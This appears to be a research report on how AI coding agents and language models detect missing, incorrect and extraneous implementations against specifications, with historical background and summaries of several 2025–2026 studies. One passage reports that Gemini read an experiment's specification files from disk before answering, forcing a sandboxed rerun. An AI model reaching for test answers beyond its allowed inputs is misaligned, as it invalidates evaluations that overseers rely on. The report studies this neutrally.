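# Checking code against its specification with AI coding agents: missing, incorrect and extraneous implementations

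## Three ways code can depart from its specification

A software specification is a written statement, usually in ordinary language, of what a program must and must not do. It may be a long document from a standards body, a product manager's page of notes kept with the code, or the paragraph of documentation above a function. A requirement is one statement in a specification that code can satisfy or violate independently of the others. "A manager must approve any refund above $500" is one requirement. Adding "and the customer must receive an email" makes it two, because code can do either without the other.

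Programmers were checking code against written specifications decades before language models existed, and some now give the job to coding agents. These are language models that can read files, search a repository (the folder with a project's code and history), edit code and run commands. To find out how well agents do this, researchers need fixed terms for what an agent is supposed to find.

Misalignment is the general term here for any place where code does not match its specification. In AI safety, the word usually describes an AI system whose goals differ from the ones its developers intended. Here it refers only to mismatches between a program and its English specification, which can occur even in code written entirely by people.

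### The three types

Take an online shop with a small refund service, whose specification includes the rule about manager approval above $500. The code can go wrong in three ways:

- Missing implementation: the specification requires something that the code does not do at all. The service pays out every refund without asking a manager.
- Incorrect implementation: the code attempts what the specification requires but does it differently from what is written. The service asks for approval only above $5,000.
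- Extraneous implementation: the code does something that the specification neither requires nor implies. The service has an endpoint (an address that other programs can call) for refunding orders in bulk, and nobody requested one.

A missing implementation differs from an incorrect one in that the code makes no attempt to meet the requirement, and this difference can be hard to see from the outside. The first two versions of the service both pay a $2,000 refund without approval. Someone who only runs the program has to think of trying a $6,000 refund as well to tell the two versions apart, while someone who reads the code sees the difference at once.

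The word "implies" in the third definition matters too. A refund service that stores its records in a database needs code to open a database connection, so the specification implies that code and doesn't need a separate requirement for it. It doesn't imply bulk refunds in the same way, although people disagree about how far a specification forbids what it doesn't mention.

### Where a search has to start

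The three types call for different searches. A missing implementation is a requirement that nothing in the code attempts. An extraneous implementation is something the code does that no requirement calls for or implies. An incorrect implementation is a pair, made up of a requirement and the code that attempts it but gets it wrong.

To find the missing approval step, a reviewer starts from the specification, picks out the $500 rule and looks for code that carries it out. Confirming that no such code exists takes work, because the step might have another name ("supervisor sign-off"), or be in a configuration file or a separate payments program that the refund service calls. A reviewer who searches for "manager", finds nothing and reports a missing implementation may have stopped too early.

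To find the bulk endpoint, the reviewer has to start from the code instead and look through the specification for a requirement that would justify the endpoint. Checking the specification line by line won't reveal it, because no requirement calls for it. Starting from the code is also usually more work. Requirements often come as a list, but nobody has listed what the code does, and much of that is supporting work, such as the database connection, which the reviewer has to recognise and let pass.

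A reviewer can find an incorrect implementation by starting from either the specification or the code. Looking for the code that implements the $500 rule leads to a comparison with 5,000, and looking for the rule behind that comparison leads back to the specification. The reviewer still has to notice that the numbers differ, but checking in both directions gives two chances to do so.

Developers of aircraft software routinely do this by keeping links, called traces, between requirements and code and following them both ways. Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?*, a guide from a company that sells requirements-management tools, describes forward tracing as confirming that every requirement has an implementation and a test, and backward tracing as confirming that some requirement justifies each line of code. Forward tracing alone would pass the refund service despite its bulk endpoint.

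### Missing, wrong and extra before coding agents

The division into three is about fifty years old. Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) describes how teams at IBM looked for errors in a program before running it. One team member, usually the coder, talked the others through the design, covering every piece of logic and taking every branch at least once, with the higher-level specifications available. When someone recognised an error, the moderator noted and classified it, and the team moved on without looking for a fix. Fagan counted as an error anything that causes a malfunction or keeps the program from achieving its "expected or previously specified results", which he said clearly includes deviations from specifications.

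The moderator's form had a row for each kind of problem, such as logic or storage usage, and columns for missing, wrong and extra. In one of Fagan's sample error lists, code that moved the wrong bytes of a date into another field was classified as wrong, a redundant check for a space character as extra, and an introductory comment that needed expansion as missing. These errors are minor compared with an unrequested refund endpoint, and Fagan's "extra" evidently covered harmless redundancy as well as unwanted functions.

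Fagan also published an excerpt from a checklist for design inspections. It has fourteen questions under "missing", four under "wrong" and one under "extra", on whether all the blocks in the design are necessary. The proportions may not mean much in an excerpt, but there is a plausible reason for them. A team that walks through a design will come across every wrong or extra item, but needs questions to bring absent ones to mind. In at least one case that Fagan reported, a COBOL program at the insurer Aetna, most of the logic errors that inspectors found were missing logic rather than incorrect design.

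IEEE (2010), the engineering association, used the same classes in its *Standard Classification for Software Anomalies*. The standard defines a defect as an imperfection in a work product that "does not meet its requirements or specifications" and needs repair or replacement. Each defect has an attribute called mode, with three sample values: wrong, for something "incorrect, inconsistent, or ambiguous"; missing, for something absent that should be present; and extra, for something "present that need not be". Organisations that followed the standard had to record a mode for every defect but could choose their own set of values. According to IEEE, the standard has been inactive since March 2020, so this report cites it as a record of the terms engineers had come to use.

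A "work product" in the IEEE standard can be the requirements document, and one of the standard's examples of a defect is a function included in the requirements that the customer's goals do not call for. Berry's *The True Cost of AI Assistance to Programming of Software* likewise divides faulty requirements into missing, wrong and extraneous ones, and cites older data in which 50 to 85 percent of defects in deployed software came from errors in the requirements. Such errors limit what comparing code with its specification can find. If the shop's owner wanted approval above $50 and somebody typed $500, code that enforces $500 agrees with its specification, and a reviewer who has only the code and the specification cannot detect the mistake.

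Aviation has a rule for the third class, which it calls "extraneous code". The term appears in DO-178C, the guidance that developers follow when they seek certification for airborne software. The series began in 1982 (Holloway and Graydon, *Explicate ’78*, 2018), and since 1992 it has set stricter objectives for software that could do more harm to an aircraft by misbehaving. The 2011 revision introduced the term, according to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), the US aviation regulator's guide for its own engineers.

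Until then the guidance had used the narrower term dead code, which is executable code that can never run. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012) explains that extraneous code includes all code or data that results from an error, whether or not it can run. Developers should remove it. They may leave it in the source only if they can show that it does not reach the executable program and that they have procedures to keep it out of future releases. The wider term is useful for code like the refund service's bulk endpoint, which is not dead code because it runs whenever someone calls it. The definition of an extraneous implementation given above is wider still, because it applies whether or not the code was added by mistake.

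DO-178C allows software to do more than the higher-level requirements specify, provided engineers record the additional behaviour as a "derived requirement" and pass it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

One way avionics engineers find unjustified code is to run the tests they wrote from the requirements and see which parts of the program no test reaches. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* mentions the remnants of a coder's abandoned approach among the things this can reveal. This method would probably also reveal the bulk endpoint, since no requirement would have led anyone to write a test for it. It would be less effective at finding extra behaviour inside code that the tests do run, such as an approval step that also posts the customer's name to a chat channel.

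### Specification-driven development

Inspection, tracing and good specifications all take a lot of work, so many projects outside fields like aviation did without them. Coding agents have made specifications more worthwhile, because an agent can follow instructions in ordinary prose and can help draft that prose in minutes. This has led to specification-driven development, a fast-growing practice in which developers write the specification first and an agent writes the code from it.

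*Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026), a guide for practitioners, distinguishes three degrees of commitment to the specification. A "spec-first" team writes a specification to guide the first version of the code and may then stop maintaining it. A "spec-anchored" team keeps the specification and code consistent throughout the software's life, typically with tests that fail when the two diverge. Under "spec-as-source", people edit only the specification, and a tool regenerates the code from it. This would eliminate misalignment if the tool generated the right code every time, but Piskala considers the approach practical only in domains where people already have reason to trust the tool to do so. In other domains, the workflow ends with a validation phase, in which the team checks whether the code meets the specification and, if it doesn't, decides which of the two should change.

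Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and Google, studied how developers handle this in practice in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built and released tools for spec-driven development, and analysed discussions on Reddit. They also compiled SpecMine, a corpus of 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public GitHub repositories. Developers first committed 99.7 percent of these files in 2025 or later, and 92 percent in 2026.

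Most of the interviewees had seen code and specification diverge, and Agarwal and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens. In implementation drift, the agent departs from the specification while writing the code. In specification decay, the code changes later and nobody updates the specification. In their example, the specification requires a login session to expire after 30 minutes, but in the code it expires after 60. This is drift if the agent wrote 60 by mistake, and decay if the team later chose 60 without updating the specification. Both cases leave the same code and specification, so a reviewer who compares them can report the disagreement but cannot tell which is wrong. The categories missing, incorrect and extraneous have the same limit, because they describe only how the code differs from the specification.

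Code can drift from its specification without containing a wrong number. One interviewee complained of an agent that "starts doing all kinds of stuff that I didn't ask it to do", which fairly describes extraneous implementations.

Nearly all the interviewees relied on agent-written tests to verify code, and only some also read the code themselves. These tests can miss departures from the specification. When one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can appear in all three. Tests also tend to check particular expected behaviours, so they may leave some of the specification's constraints untested. And tests written from requirements don't catch behaviour that no requirement covers, so every test for the $500 rule can pass while the bulk endpoint remains open.

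Some participants described comparing the code directly with the specification, mainly when a change was complete and much less as an ongoing check over the life of the software. OpenSpec, the tool behind most of the files in the 266 active repositories that the researchers examined closely, has a command for checking the implementation against the current change. The study did not establish whether any tool keeps checking after that. Participants who wanted to catch later mismatches had built their own checks, which were costly and, when agents ran them, unreliable. One interviewee's verification command worked about half the time.

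The timing matters because a new change can break an old requirement. Suppose a developer adds partial refunds to the service a year later. The new specification covers the amounts and the customer's receipt but does not mention manager approval, because another file already covers it. The agent writes a new payment path that skips the approval step. The new code passes a check against the new specification, but the $500 rule no longer holds for partial refunds. To notice the problem, somebody has to know which older specifications the change affects, and one interviewee thought a small change might relate to ten other features.

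Agarwal and colleagues doubt that current checking methods will scale, partly for this reason and partly because the number of specifications grows along with the code. They also note that an agent may accept code as consistent with a vague requirement that several different programs would satisfy. Specifications that describe how to build the software can also lead reviewers to report mismatches that no user would notice. An estimated 77.6 percent of the files in the smaller sample contained such details, and three-quarters of those named things like particular functions, data structures or library versions. Renaming one of these functions makes the specification out of date, even though the program does exactly what it did before.

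The interviewees were volunteers interested in the practice, and their accounts show that these habits exist but not how common they are. The researchers also did not measure how often the specifications in SpecMine disagree with the code next to them. They leave that for future work, so there is no figure here for the size of the problem in ordinary projects.

### Counting what an agent finds

"About half the time" is an impression, and it doesn't distinguish between the command missing real problems and flagging correct code, which researchers count separately. Suppose the refund service contains ten known misalignments, and an agent submits eight reports, each about a different place in the code. Six are correct, and two are false alarms, which are reports or failing checks against code that satisfies the specification. Recall is the share of known misalignments that the agent reports,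 here six out of ten, or 60 percent. Precision is the share of the agent's reports that are real misalignments, here six out of eight, or 75 percent.

In 1976, Fagan computed a measure close to recall, which he called error detection efficiency. It is the number of errors an inspection finds divided by the number in the product before the inspection. For the Aetna program, it was 82 percent. Inspectors found 38 errors per thousand statements, later testing found another 8, and none appeared in six months of actual use. The total includes only errors that someone found, so any error that stayed hidden for those six months made the inspection look better than it was. Researchers who test coding agents can avoid this problem by planting the defects themselves, so that they know from the start what there is to find.

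A single recall figure still doesn't show which kinds of misalignment an agent misses. If four of the ten misalignments in the refund service are extraneous, an agent that works only from the specification will miss all four however carefully it reads, so its recall cannot exceed 60 percent.

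## Small programs reviewed with and without their specification

The simplest test of a reviewer is one short function with one planted defect and no repository to search. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, ran three such experiments for *The Specification as Quality Gate*, a paper on what AI reviewers can find when given code without its specification.

Each experiment used five Python functions, each with one planted defect. A model reviewed each function five times without a specification in its prompt. Zietsman also wrote an executable specification for each function, meaning examples in structured English that a tool can run as tests. In one example from the paper, requesting the second page of a ten-item list, with five items per page, must return items 6 to 10. The tests caught every planted defect, but Zietsman had written each one to catch a known defect, so this was almost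 guaranteed and the reviewers' results are more informative.

### Conventions that the code does not reveal

The first experiment used five textbook mistakes, such as a wrong stopping condition in a search loop and a leap-year function that mishandles century years. Claude found all of them in every run. Most programmers would recognise these mistakes without a specification, and evidently Claude could too.

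In the second experiment, each function looked sensible but broke a professional convention. Claude reviewed each one five times, with these results:

- Insurance: the function divided a yearly premium by 365 instead of by the actual number of days. Claude found this in all five runs.
- Tax: it applied one flat rate instead of a separate rate for each bracket. Claude found this in all five runs.
- Aircraft maintenance: it called for maintenance only when a plane had passed its limits for both flight hours and flight cycles, when either should be enough. Claude found this in all five runs.
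- Company shares: it sized a pool of share options from the company's valuation after an investment instead of before it. Claude found this in four runs.
- Interest rates: it estimated rates between two known points linearly, where the bond-market convention is log-linear. Claude never found this.

Zietsman attributes this to clues that remained in the insurance, tax and maintenance functions. For example, a hard-coded 365 looks suspicious to programmers, and the parameter names in the maintenance function hinted at the right rule. The interest-rate function looked like ordinary, competent code. In all five runs, Claude raised a different concern, about whether the input was sorted, and declared the function correct.

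These figures come from a second attempt. In the first, each function's docstring (the short description at the top of a function) stated the convention. Zietsman realised that Claude was comparing the code with the docstrings, which had accidentally become a specification, and replaced them with neutral ones.

The third experiment used five new functions and four reviewers from three model families. Amazon Q runs on a version of Claude, so two of the reviewers are related. The table gives the number of runs, out of five, in which each reviewer found the defect.

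| Function | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Gemini | Amazon Q (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gas-day boundary (energy industry) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in ship numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In 19 of the 20 combinations, the reviewer found the defect either every time or never, so asking the same model again would rarely have helped. This consistency fits Zietsman's account, in which a model finds such a defect if it learned the convention in training and otherwise has nothing to compare the code with.

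The fuel function swapped the reserve fuel requirements in international aviation rules, which are 30 minutes for jets and 45 for piston aircraft. Without the specification, Claude stated the swapped numbers as the official rule in every run and approved the code. The medical function broke a guideline that codes for external causes of injury cannot be a patient's principal diagnosis. No reviewer noticed this error in 20 attempts. Zietsman infers that the guideline was absent from all the models' training data, but a model might have learned it and failed to apply it.

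Zietsman calls the results directional and lists several reasons for caution. They come from a handful of functions designed to test the hypothesis, not from defects in real software. During the first Gemini run, the model read the experiment's specification files from the disk before answering, so Zietsman repeated the run in a sandbox. Amazon Q's score on the gas-day function fell from five out of five to two when Zietsman removed an unused import of a time-handling tool. A single line may be enough of a hint to change the result, so anyone who plants defects should check the surrounding code for hints.

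The experiments also included no correct functions, so a reviewer that reported a problem in every function could have scored 100 percent. Apart from the accident with the docstrings, no reviewer was given the specification, so the experiments show what a reviewer misses without it but not how much having it would help.

The gain could be large in ordinary business software. The conventions in these experiments are all public, so a model could have learned any of them in training, but the refund service's $500 approval rule is one company's private decision, which a reviewer would not learn from public text.

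### Tests written with and without the rules

Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, measured that gain using tests instead of reviews. They gave a model a ticket, the kind of brief request a programmer might get from a colleague, and kept whatever mistakes it made in writing the function, without planting any.

The tickets deliberately left some cases open. For example, the ticket for a function that limits a number to a range did not cover the case where the lower limit is above the upper one. The full specification, a list of about five rules per function, required an error in that case, but all six drafts of the function left out the check. Most of the defects were missing implementations like this one, typically of a rule about invalid input. The omission is still a mismatch with the specification, even though the model that wrote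 the code was never given the rule.

For the main comparison, two models wrote 48 drafts of eight functions. Thirty were faulty according to a hand-written test suite that no model saw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests without seeing the drafts, and a faulty draft counted as caught if it failed at least one of these tests. Haeri and Ghelichi varied the information and instructions they gave Sonnet for writing the tests.

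| What the tester worked from | Faulty drafts caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Ticket only | 0 |
| Ticket only, with twice as many tests | 3 |
| Ticket, with an instruction to plan which behaviours to test | 2 |
| Ticket, with an instruction to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 |
| Ticket, with random inputs and general properties to check | 28 |
| Ticket and specification, as a plain paragraph | 27 |
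| Ticket and specification, as a list with one test per rule | 30 |

The contrast between 27 and 2 is the study's clearest evidence that the content of the specification matters more than a methodical approach to testing. But it overstates the practical benefit, because nobody told the planning tester to think about invalid inputs, where the defects were. A reminder to do so raised the score to 18 without any specification, so the difference between 27 and 18 is probably a better measure of what the specification adds.

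The 30 drafts also cover only five functions, with six drafts of each. When given the paragraph, the tester caught every faulty draft of four functions and half the drafts of the fifth, which splits a sum of money into near-equal parts. It had the relevant rule but did not always write a test that exposed the violation. The same thing happened with a function that cuts a list into chunks. The rule required a chunk size of at least 1. The tester tried 0, which already produced an error, but not −1, which would have revealed the defect.

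### Invented requirements

The score of 28 came from property-based testing, in which the tester states general properties, such as that the output is always sorted, and a program checks them on many random inputs. This method needs no list of rules and did about as well as the tester with the paragraph. But two of the fifteen sets of properties required a function for reading Roman numerals to reject "IIII". The specification prohibited invalid characters but did not mention "IIII", and the reference implementation, which Haeri and Ghelichi used as the standard of correct behaviour, read it as 4, so those two sets of tests would have failed correct code.

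The same problem arises when a model writes the rules itself. It can guess which cases need a rule more easily than it can guess the rule. When Haeri and Ghelichi asked Sonnet to list the rules from the ticket alone, its list mostly restated the ticket, so tests based on it caught only 47 percent of the faulty drafts. When they asked it to concentrate on errors and boundary cases, the tests caught every faulty draft but also failed a third of the correct ones. One invented rule made the Roman-numeral reader case-sensitive.

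Haeri and Ghelichi repeated the experiment with GPT-5.3-codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash, each of which wrote the code, the tests and the repairs. When the models had the ticket and a reminder about edge cases, Codex's tests caught 16 of 18 faulty drafts and Gemini's caught 20 of 24. With the rules, both models' tests caught every faulty draft. The difference was larger after the models used the failing tests to repair the code. Without the rules, 72 percent of each model's programs ended up correct, compared with 100 percent for Codex and 92 percent for Gemini with them. A test with the wrong expected answer can still fail on a faulty draft, but it then leads the model to repair the code towards the wrong behaviour.

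The benefit depends a good deal on the tester. In a later run, Haeri and Ghelichi gave six testers the same faulty drafts through a different service. Sonnet 4.6 caught all 30 without the rules, up from 18, so the rules could not improve its score. Opus 4.8, a larger model, caught half without them and all with them. No tester did worse with the rules, but the change in Sonnet's score is a reason not to rely on any single percentage from the study.

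The researchers could have chosen rules that suited their method, so they also ran a test that used Python's standard library as the standard. Models rewrote eight of the library's functions from vague tickets. The tester given the library's documented rules caught every faulty version and failed no correct ones. The tester given a reminder about edge cases caught 83 percent of the faulty versions, and failed correct code in 68 percent of its checks because it guessed wrongly how the library behaves.

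The rules made no difference when the task description already fully specified the program's behavior. On 24 problems from HumanEval, a widely used set of programming exercises, five models produced 360 programs, of which 22 were faulty. Tests written from the rules caught 13 of the faulty programs, and tests written from the description with a reminder about edge cases caught 14.

A poor specification reduces the benefit too. When Haeri and Ghelichi deleted the rules about invalid input, detection fell from 30 drafts to 6.

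### What happens when the reviewer sees the code

In all these experiments the tester worked without seeing the code. Haeri and Ghelichi also tried showing it 24 of the faulty drafts. With the rules, it still caught all 24. Without the rules, the number it caught fell from 7 to 0, because it assumed the code's behaviour was intended and wrote tests to match.

A reviewer that has the specification can still approve incorrect code. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) describes a program that was supposed to name the winner of a coin game between Alice and Bob. The specification said Alice plays first, so she should have won on one simple input, but the program named Bob. A model given both the specification and the code traced this input through the code, got "Bob" and approved the program.

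Tambon and Papadakis propose hiding the code. Their method has four steps:

1. A model reads the specification and describes different situations that the program should handle.
2. It writes inputs for each situation, and a computer runs the program on them.
3. A model sees the specification, one input and the program's output, and judges whether the output is right.
4. The share of outputs that it accepts becomes a score, and a program below a set threshold counts as faulty.

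The evaluation used three open models on programming-contest problems. It measured how well the verdicts matched the truth with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for guesses. The method improved on a model that read the specification and code together by up to 39 percent. It can't completely replace reading the code, because it discards inputs that crash the program and so could miss a crash on valid input.

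The two studies differ on whether seeing the code harms the review when the reviewer also has a specification. This may be because they used different models. Tambon and Papadakis chose models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, while Haeri and Ghelichi used Sonnet 4.6. The tasks also differed. Sonnet had to turn each rule in a short list into a test, which keeps attention on the rule, whereas the smaller models had to judge a whole program at once.

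### Correct programs judged wrong

A reviewer can also reject code that does exactly what its specification requires. Jin and Chen (2025) measured this in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* by giving three models only correct programs, taken from HumanEval, MBPP (a larger set of short Python tasks) and QuixBugs (a small set of classic algorithms). Each model saw a program and its description and had to answer yes or no to whether the code met the requirement. One prompt asked only for this verdict, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for an explanation and a fix.

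The table shows the percentage of correct programs that each model rejected. The three figures in each cell are for a verdict alone, a verdict with an explanation, and a verdict with an explanation and a fix.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.6 / 78.0 / 89.0 | 36.3 / 61.8 / 69.1 | 37.5 / 50.0 / 70.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.9 / 43.3 / 47.0 | 33.5 / 35.1 / 38.5 | 27.5 / 25.0 / 27.5 |
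| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.0 / 30.5 / 33.0 | 43.1 / 33.9 / 44.7 | 20.0 / 22.5 / 25.0 |

Asking the models for more than a verdict usually made their verdicts worse, and GPT-4o's far worse. But asking for an explanation improved Claude's verdicts on MBPP and slightly improved Gemini's on QuixBugs.

Jin and Chen attribute the increase to a bias towards over-correction, in which a model asked for a fix assumes that something needs fixing. The order of the steps could also matter. The model had to give its verdict before its explanation, so the results provide little evidence about whether writing out an analysis first would help.

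Jin and Chen tried two prompts that put the analysis first. One had the model list the obligations in the requirement and check the code against each. The other had it summarise what the program should do, describe what the code does and compare the two point by point. The second prompt cut GPT-4o's wrong rejections on HumanEval from 47.6 to 14.6 percent. Most other results also improved, though Gemini's on MBPP got slightly worse. However, the study included no faulty programs, so a model that had only become more lenient would have shown the same improvement.

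Jin and Chen (2026) filled that gap in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* by pairing every correct program with a faulty version, for more than 1,400 programs in all. They kept GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, replaced Claude 3.5 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and added two small open models.

The models still rejected correct code far more often than they accepted faulty code. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, asked only for a verdict on MBPP programs, rejected 58.5 percent of the correct ones and accepted 6.6 percent of the faulty ones. On HumanEval, also asking it for an explanation and a fix lowered wrong acceptances from 2.4 to 0.6 percent but raised wrong rejections from 26.2 to 36.0 percent. The same change raised GPT-4o's wrong rejections much more, from 43 to 120, while its wrong acceptances fell from 4 to 0, so its total mistakes more than doubled. Some teams might accept that many false alarms where a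 faulty program could do serious harm, but most would stop reading the reports.

Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons behind 4,190 wrong rejections. In 48 percent, the model's stated reason was faulty logic, often without an input that would prove it. In 14 percent, the model added a requirement that the description did not contain, like the tester that would not allow "IIII". Misreadings of the description and complaints about boundary cases together made up another quarter. Objections to style or speed were rare.

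Some of the rejections may have been justified. The descriptions are short, and Jin and Chen acknowledge that a benchmark's official solution may be only one of several reasonable readings. The figures are also unstable. With the verdict-only prompt, GPT-4o rejected 47.6 percent of correct HumanEval programs in the 2025 study and 26.2 percent in the 2026 one.

All these models are several generations old, so their percentages shouldn't be read as estimates for current agents. But the underlying problem remained in mid-2026. In Haeri and Ghelichi's comparison of six testers, GPT-5.5 wrote tests that failed 56 percent of correct drafts when it had only the ticket and a reminder about edge cases, and none when it had the rules. Agents that check whole repositories also raise false alarms.

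The most effective remedy Jin and Chen tested was to run the code. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, a filter ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If the original passed and the fix either changed nothing or broke something, the filter overruled the rejection. Across the five models, the average rate of wrong rejections on HumanEval fell from 54.8 to 16.3 percent, while wrong acceptances rose slightly for most of the models. A team that has only a specification couldn't expect as much improvement, because the benchmark's tests come close to defining the correct behavior. But it could still ask a reviewer for an input on which the code misbehaves, run the code on that input, and check the result against the specification.

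### Absent and unrequested behaviour beyond one function

None of these experiments measured whether a model can establish that a check is missing from a repository. A reviewer can confirm that a single function lacks a check by reading it to the end, but in a repository the check may be somewhere else, like the refund service's approval step.

Experiments on small programs provide even less evidence about extraneous implementations. The closest is a 2026 study in which some of the faulty programs contained what Jin and Chen call excess logic. When a reviewer correctly rejected a program, GPT-4o judged whether its explanation named the right kind of defect. The explanation matched in 81 percent of cases of missing logic, but named the wrong kind of defect in 55 percent of cases of excess logic. So the reviewers often rejected a program with excess logic without identifying that logic as the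 cause of its wrong results.

Even there, the extra code caused an error that a test could detect. But an unrequested feature may leave every required output correct. For example, Opus 4.8's draft of a function that expands ranges such as "3-6" into a list of numbers also strips spaces around the input. This was not in the ticket or the rules, but Haeri and Ghelichi mention it as a sign of careful code.

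## Scientific papers compared with their published code

Researchers in computational fields often publish their code with their papers. The paper describes a method in prose and formulas, and the code should implement it, so a reviewer can treat the paper as the specification. AI reviewers already do this to some extent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) examines AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals and lists 28 instances in which a reviewer used the submitted code to support or refute something in the manuscript.

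Papers paired with their published code make a more realistic test than single functions, because a research repository usually has many files and wasn't written to test a reviewer. People who tried to use the code or repeat the study have sometimes reported publicly where the code departs from the paper. Researchers can compile those reports into a list of known misalignments and score an agent's findings against it.

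Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SCICOQA*, built an answer key of 635 misalignments, which they call discrepancies, and tested 22 language models on it. Their three types correspond to the three in this report:

- Code omission (missing implementation): the paper describes a step that is absent from the repository. One paper trained a classifier on a mix of original and computer-generated images of handwritten digits, but the published code trained it on the generated images alone.
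- Difference (incorrect implementation): the code follows a different logic from the paper. One paper defined a model's confidence on a question as the share of its sampled answers that were correct. The code assigned full confidence if even one answer was correct.
- Paper omission (extraneous implementation): the code contains an important component that the paper does not describe. One paper adjusted the signals inside a neural network with a scaling factor and a shift. The code first put both through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1.

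The third match is the loosest because a product specification tells programmers what to build, while a paper often describes code that already exists. The usual fix for a paper omission may therefore be to add a sentence to the paper. The types can also overlap. For example, the paper's formula put no limits on the scaling factor or the shift, so the sigmoid could equally count as a difference.

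Baumgärtner and Gurevych counted only mismatches that meaningfully change the scientific method. They excluded bugs unrelated to anything in the paper, default settings that a user can change to the paper's values, and routine engineering, such as adding a tiny number to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

### Finding real discrepancies

Of the 635 discrepancies, 92 are real. Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected them in four steps:

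1. They searched GitHub for repositories that link to a paper and gathered 10,636 issues (public comments in which users report problems) from 1,890 of them. A small language model picked out 232 issues that seemed to report a mismatch with the paper. The researchers read these and kept 59.
2. They gathered 171 reproducibility papers, in which researchers describe an attempt to repeat somebody else's study. GPT-5 extracted 132 possible discrepancies, and the researchers kept 65.
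3. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received the paper, the code and the reported problem, and judged whether the discrepancy existed. The researchers settled the cases on which the two models disagreed. This left 42 discrepancies from GitHub and 50 from reproducibility papers.
4. The two models wrote descriptions of each discrepancy in a standard form: what the paper describes, what the code does and how they differ. These descriptions became the answer key.

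Authors sometimes fix their code after a complaint, so the researchers used each repository as it stood on the date of the report.

This procedure gives good reason to believe the 92 discrepancies are real, but they may be easier to find than most. Someone had already noticed each one, and the third step removed any that neither model could confirm even after reading the complaint.

### Planting more of them

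Nearly all the real discrepancies come from AI research, because other fields have few public reports of such discrepancies. To cover more fields, Baumgärtner and Gurevych had GPT-5 insert discrepancies into 204 repositories, half from computer science and half from fields such as physics, statistics and quantitative biology.

GPT-5 read each paper with its code and proposed five small changes. Each had to affect a central idea of the paper and either conflict with the text or add an important concept that the text left out. The changes could not include comments that gave them away or be recognisable as mistakes from the code alone. The researchers then sampled up to three changes per repository, each in a different file. They later added 13 paper omissions, the hardest type for models, bringing the total to 543.

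On average, each change GPT-5 made removed about three lines and added about two. For example, in a repository for predicting how small molecules bind to proteins, the code was supposed to keep the parts of the protein within a set distance of any atom in the molecule. GPT-5 made it measure the distance from the molecule's centre instead.

The planted discrepancies have a different mix of types from the real ones. According to the project's web page, UKP Lab's *SciCoQA* (2026), differences make up 78 percent of the planted set and 55 percent of the real one, code omissions 10 and 13 percent, and paper omissions 12 and 32 percent.

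### How the models were tested

Each model received a single prompt with the paper's text, without figures or references, a list of the repository's files, and the contents of the code, configuration and documentation files. The median paper and codebase together came to about 57,000 tokens (word fragments). If the material was too long for a model, the researchers dropped files from the end. The models had no tools to search the repository or run anything, so the results apply to language models reading code rather than to coding agents.

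The model had to list every discrepancy it found, using the same three-part description as the answer key. Another model, GPT-OSS 20B, then checked whether any item on the list described the known discrepancy. Wording and minor details could differ, but a different problem in the same part of the code did not count as a match. For real discrepancies, matching either model's description was enough.

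Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked this judge against 1,039 of their own decisions. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 87.5 percent. Because the judge makes some mistakes and there are only 92 real discrepancies, a difference of two or three points between models is weak evidence that one is better.

The main test measured only recall, because a reported discrepancy that was missing from the answer key could still be genuine.

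### Results by type, length and field

The table shows the percentage of discrepancies that six of the strongest models found. The last three columns combine real and planted discrepancies.

| Model | Real | Planted | Missing | Incorrect | Extraneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.3 | 70.0 | 70.1 | 68.0 | 51.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.7 | 64.3 | 70.1 | 63.8 | 45.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.7 | 56.4 | 62.7 | 56.4 | 41.9 |
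| GPT-OSS 20B | 42.4 | 47.1 | 61.2 | 45.5 | 40.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.1 | 48.4 | 46.3 | 49.7 | 34.4 |
| GPT-5 Codex | 27.2 | 48.6 | 59.7 | 46.9 | 28.0 |

The best result on real discrepancies was 43 out of 92 (46.7 percent). The newest of these models came out in February 2026, so the figures are not estimates for current agents.

All six models did worst on extraneous implementations, where, as Baumgärtner and Gurevych note, the paper contains no statement to check the code against.

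Two features of the test probably widened the gap. About a third of the extraneous items are real, compared with a ninth of the incorrect ones, and real items were harder. For GPT-5, this difference in mix alone would account for about 6 of the 16 points observed. The instructions may also have contributed, because they defined a discrepancy as a mismatch between what the paper states and what the code implements, which does not clearly cover a component that the paper never mentions. They also told models not to report information missing from the paper, such as training settings. However, they also told models not to report code that had not been provided, and most models still did best on missing implementations.

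Recall fell as the prompt grew longer. GPT-5 found 77.5 percent of the discrepancies when all the relevant code appeared within the first 32,000 tokens, but 50.7 percent when some of it appeared after 131,000 tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall fell from 64.4 to 37.3 percent. Nearly all the relevant files fitted into these models' prompts, so the drop came from the difficulty of working with so much text rather than from missing files.

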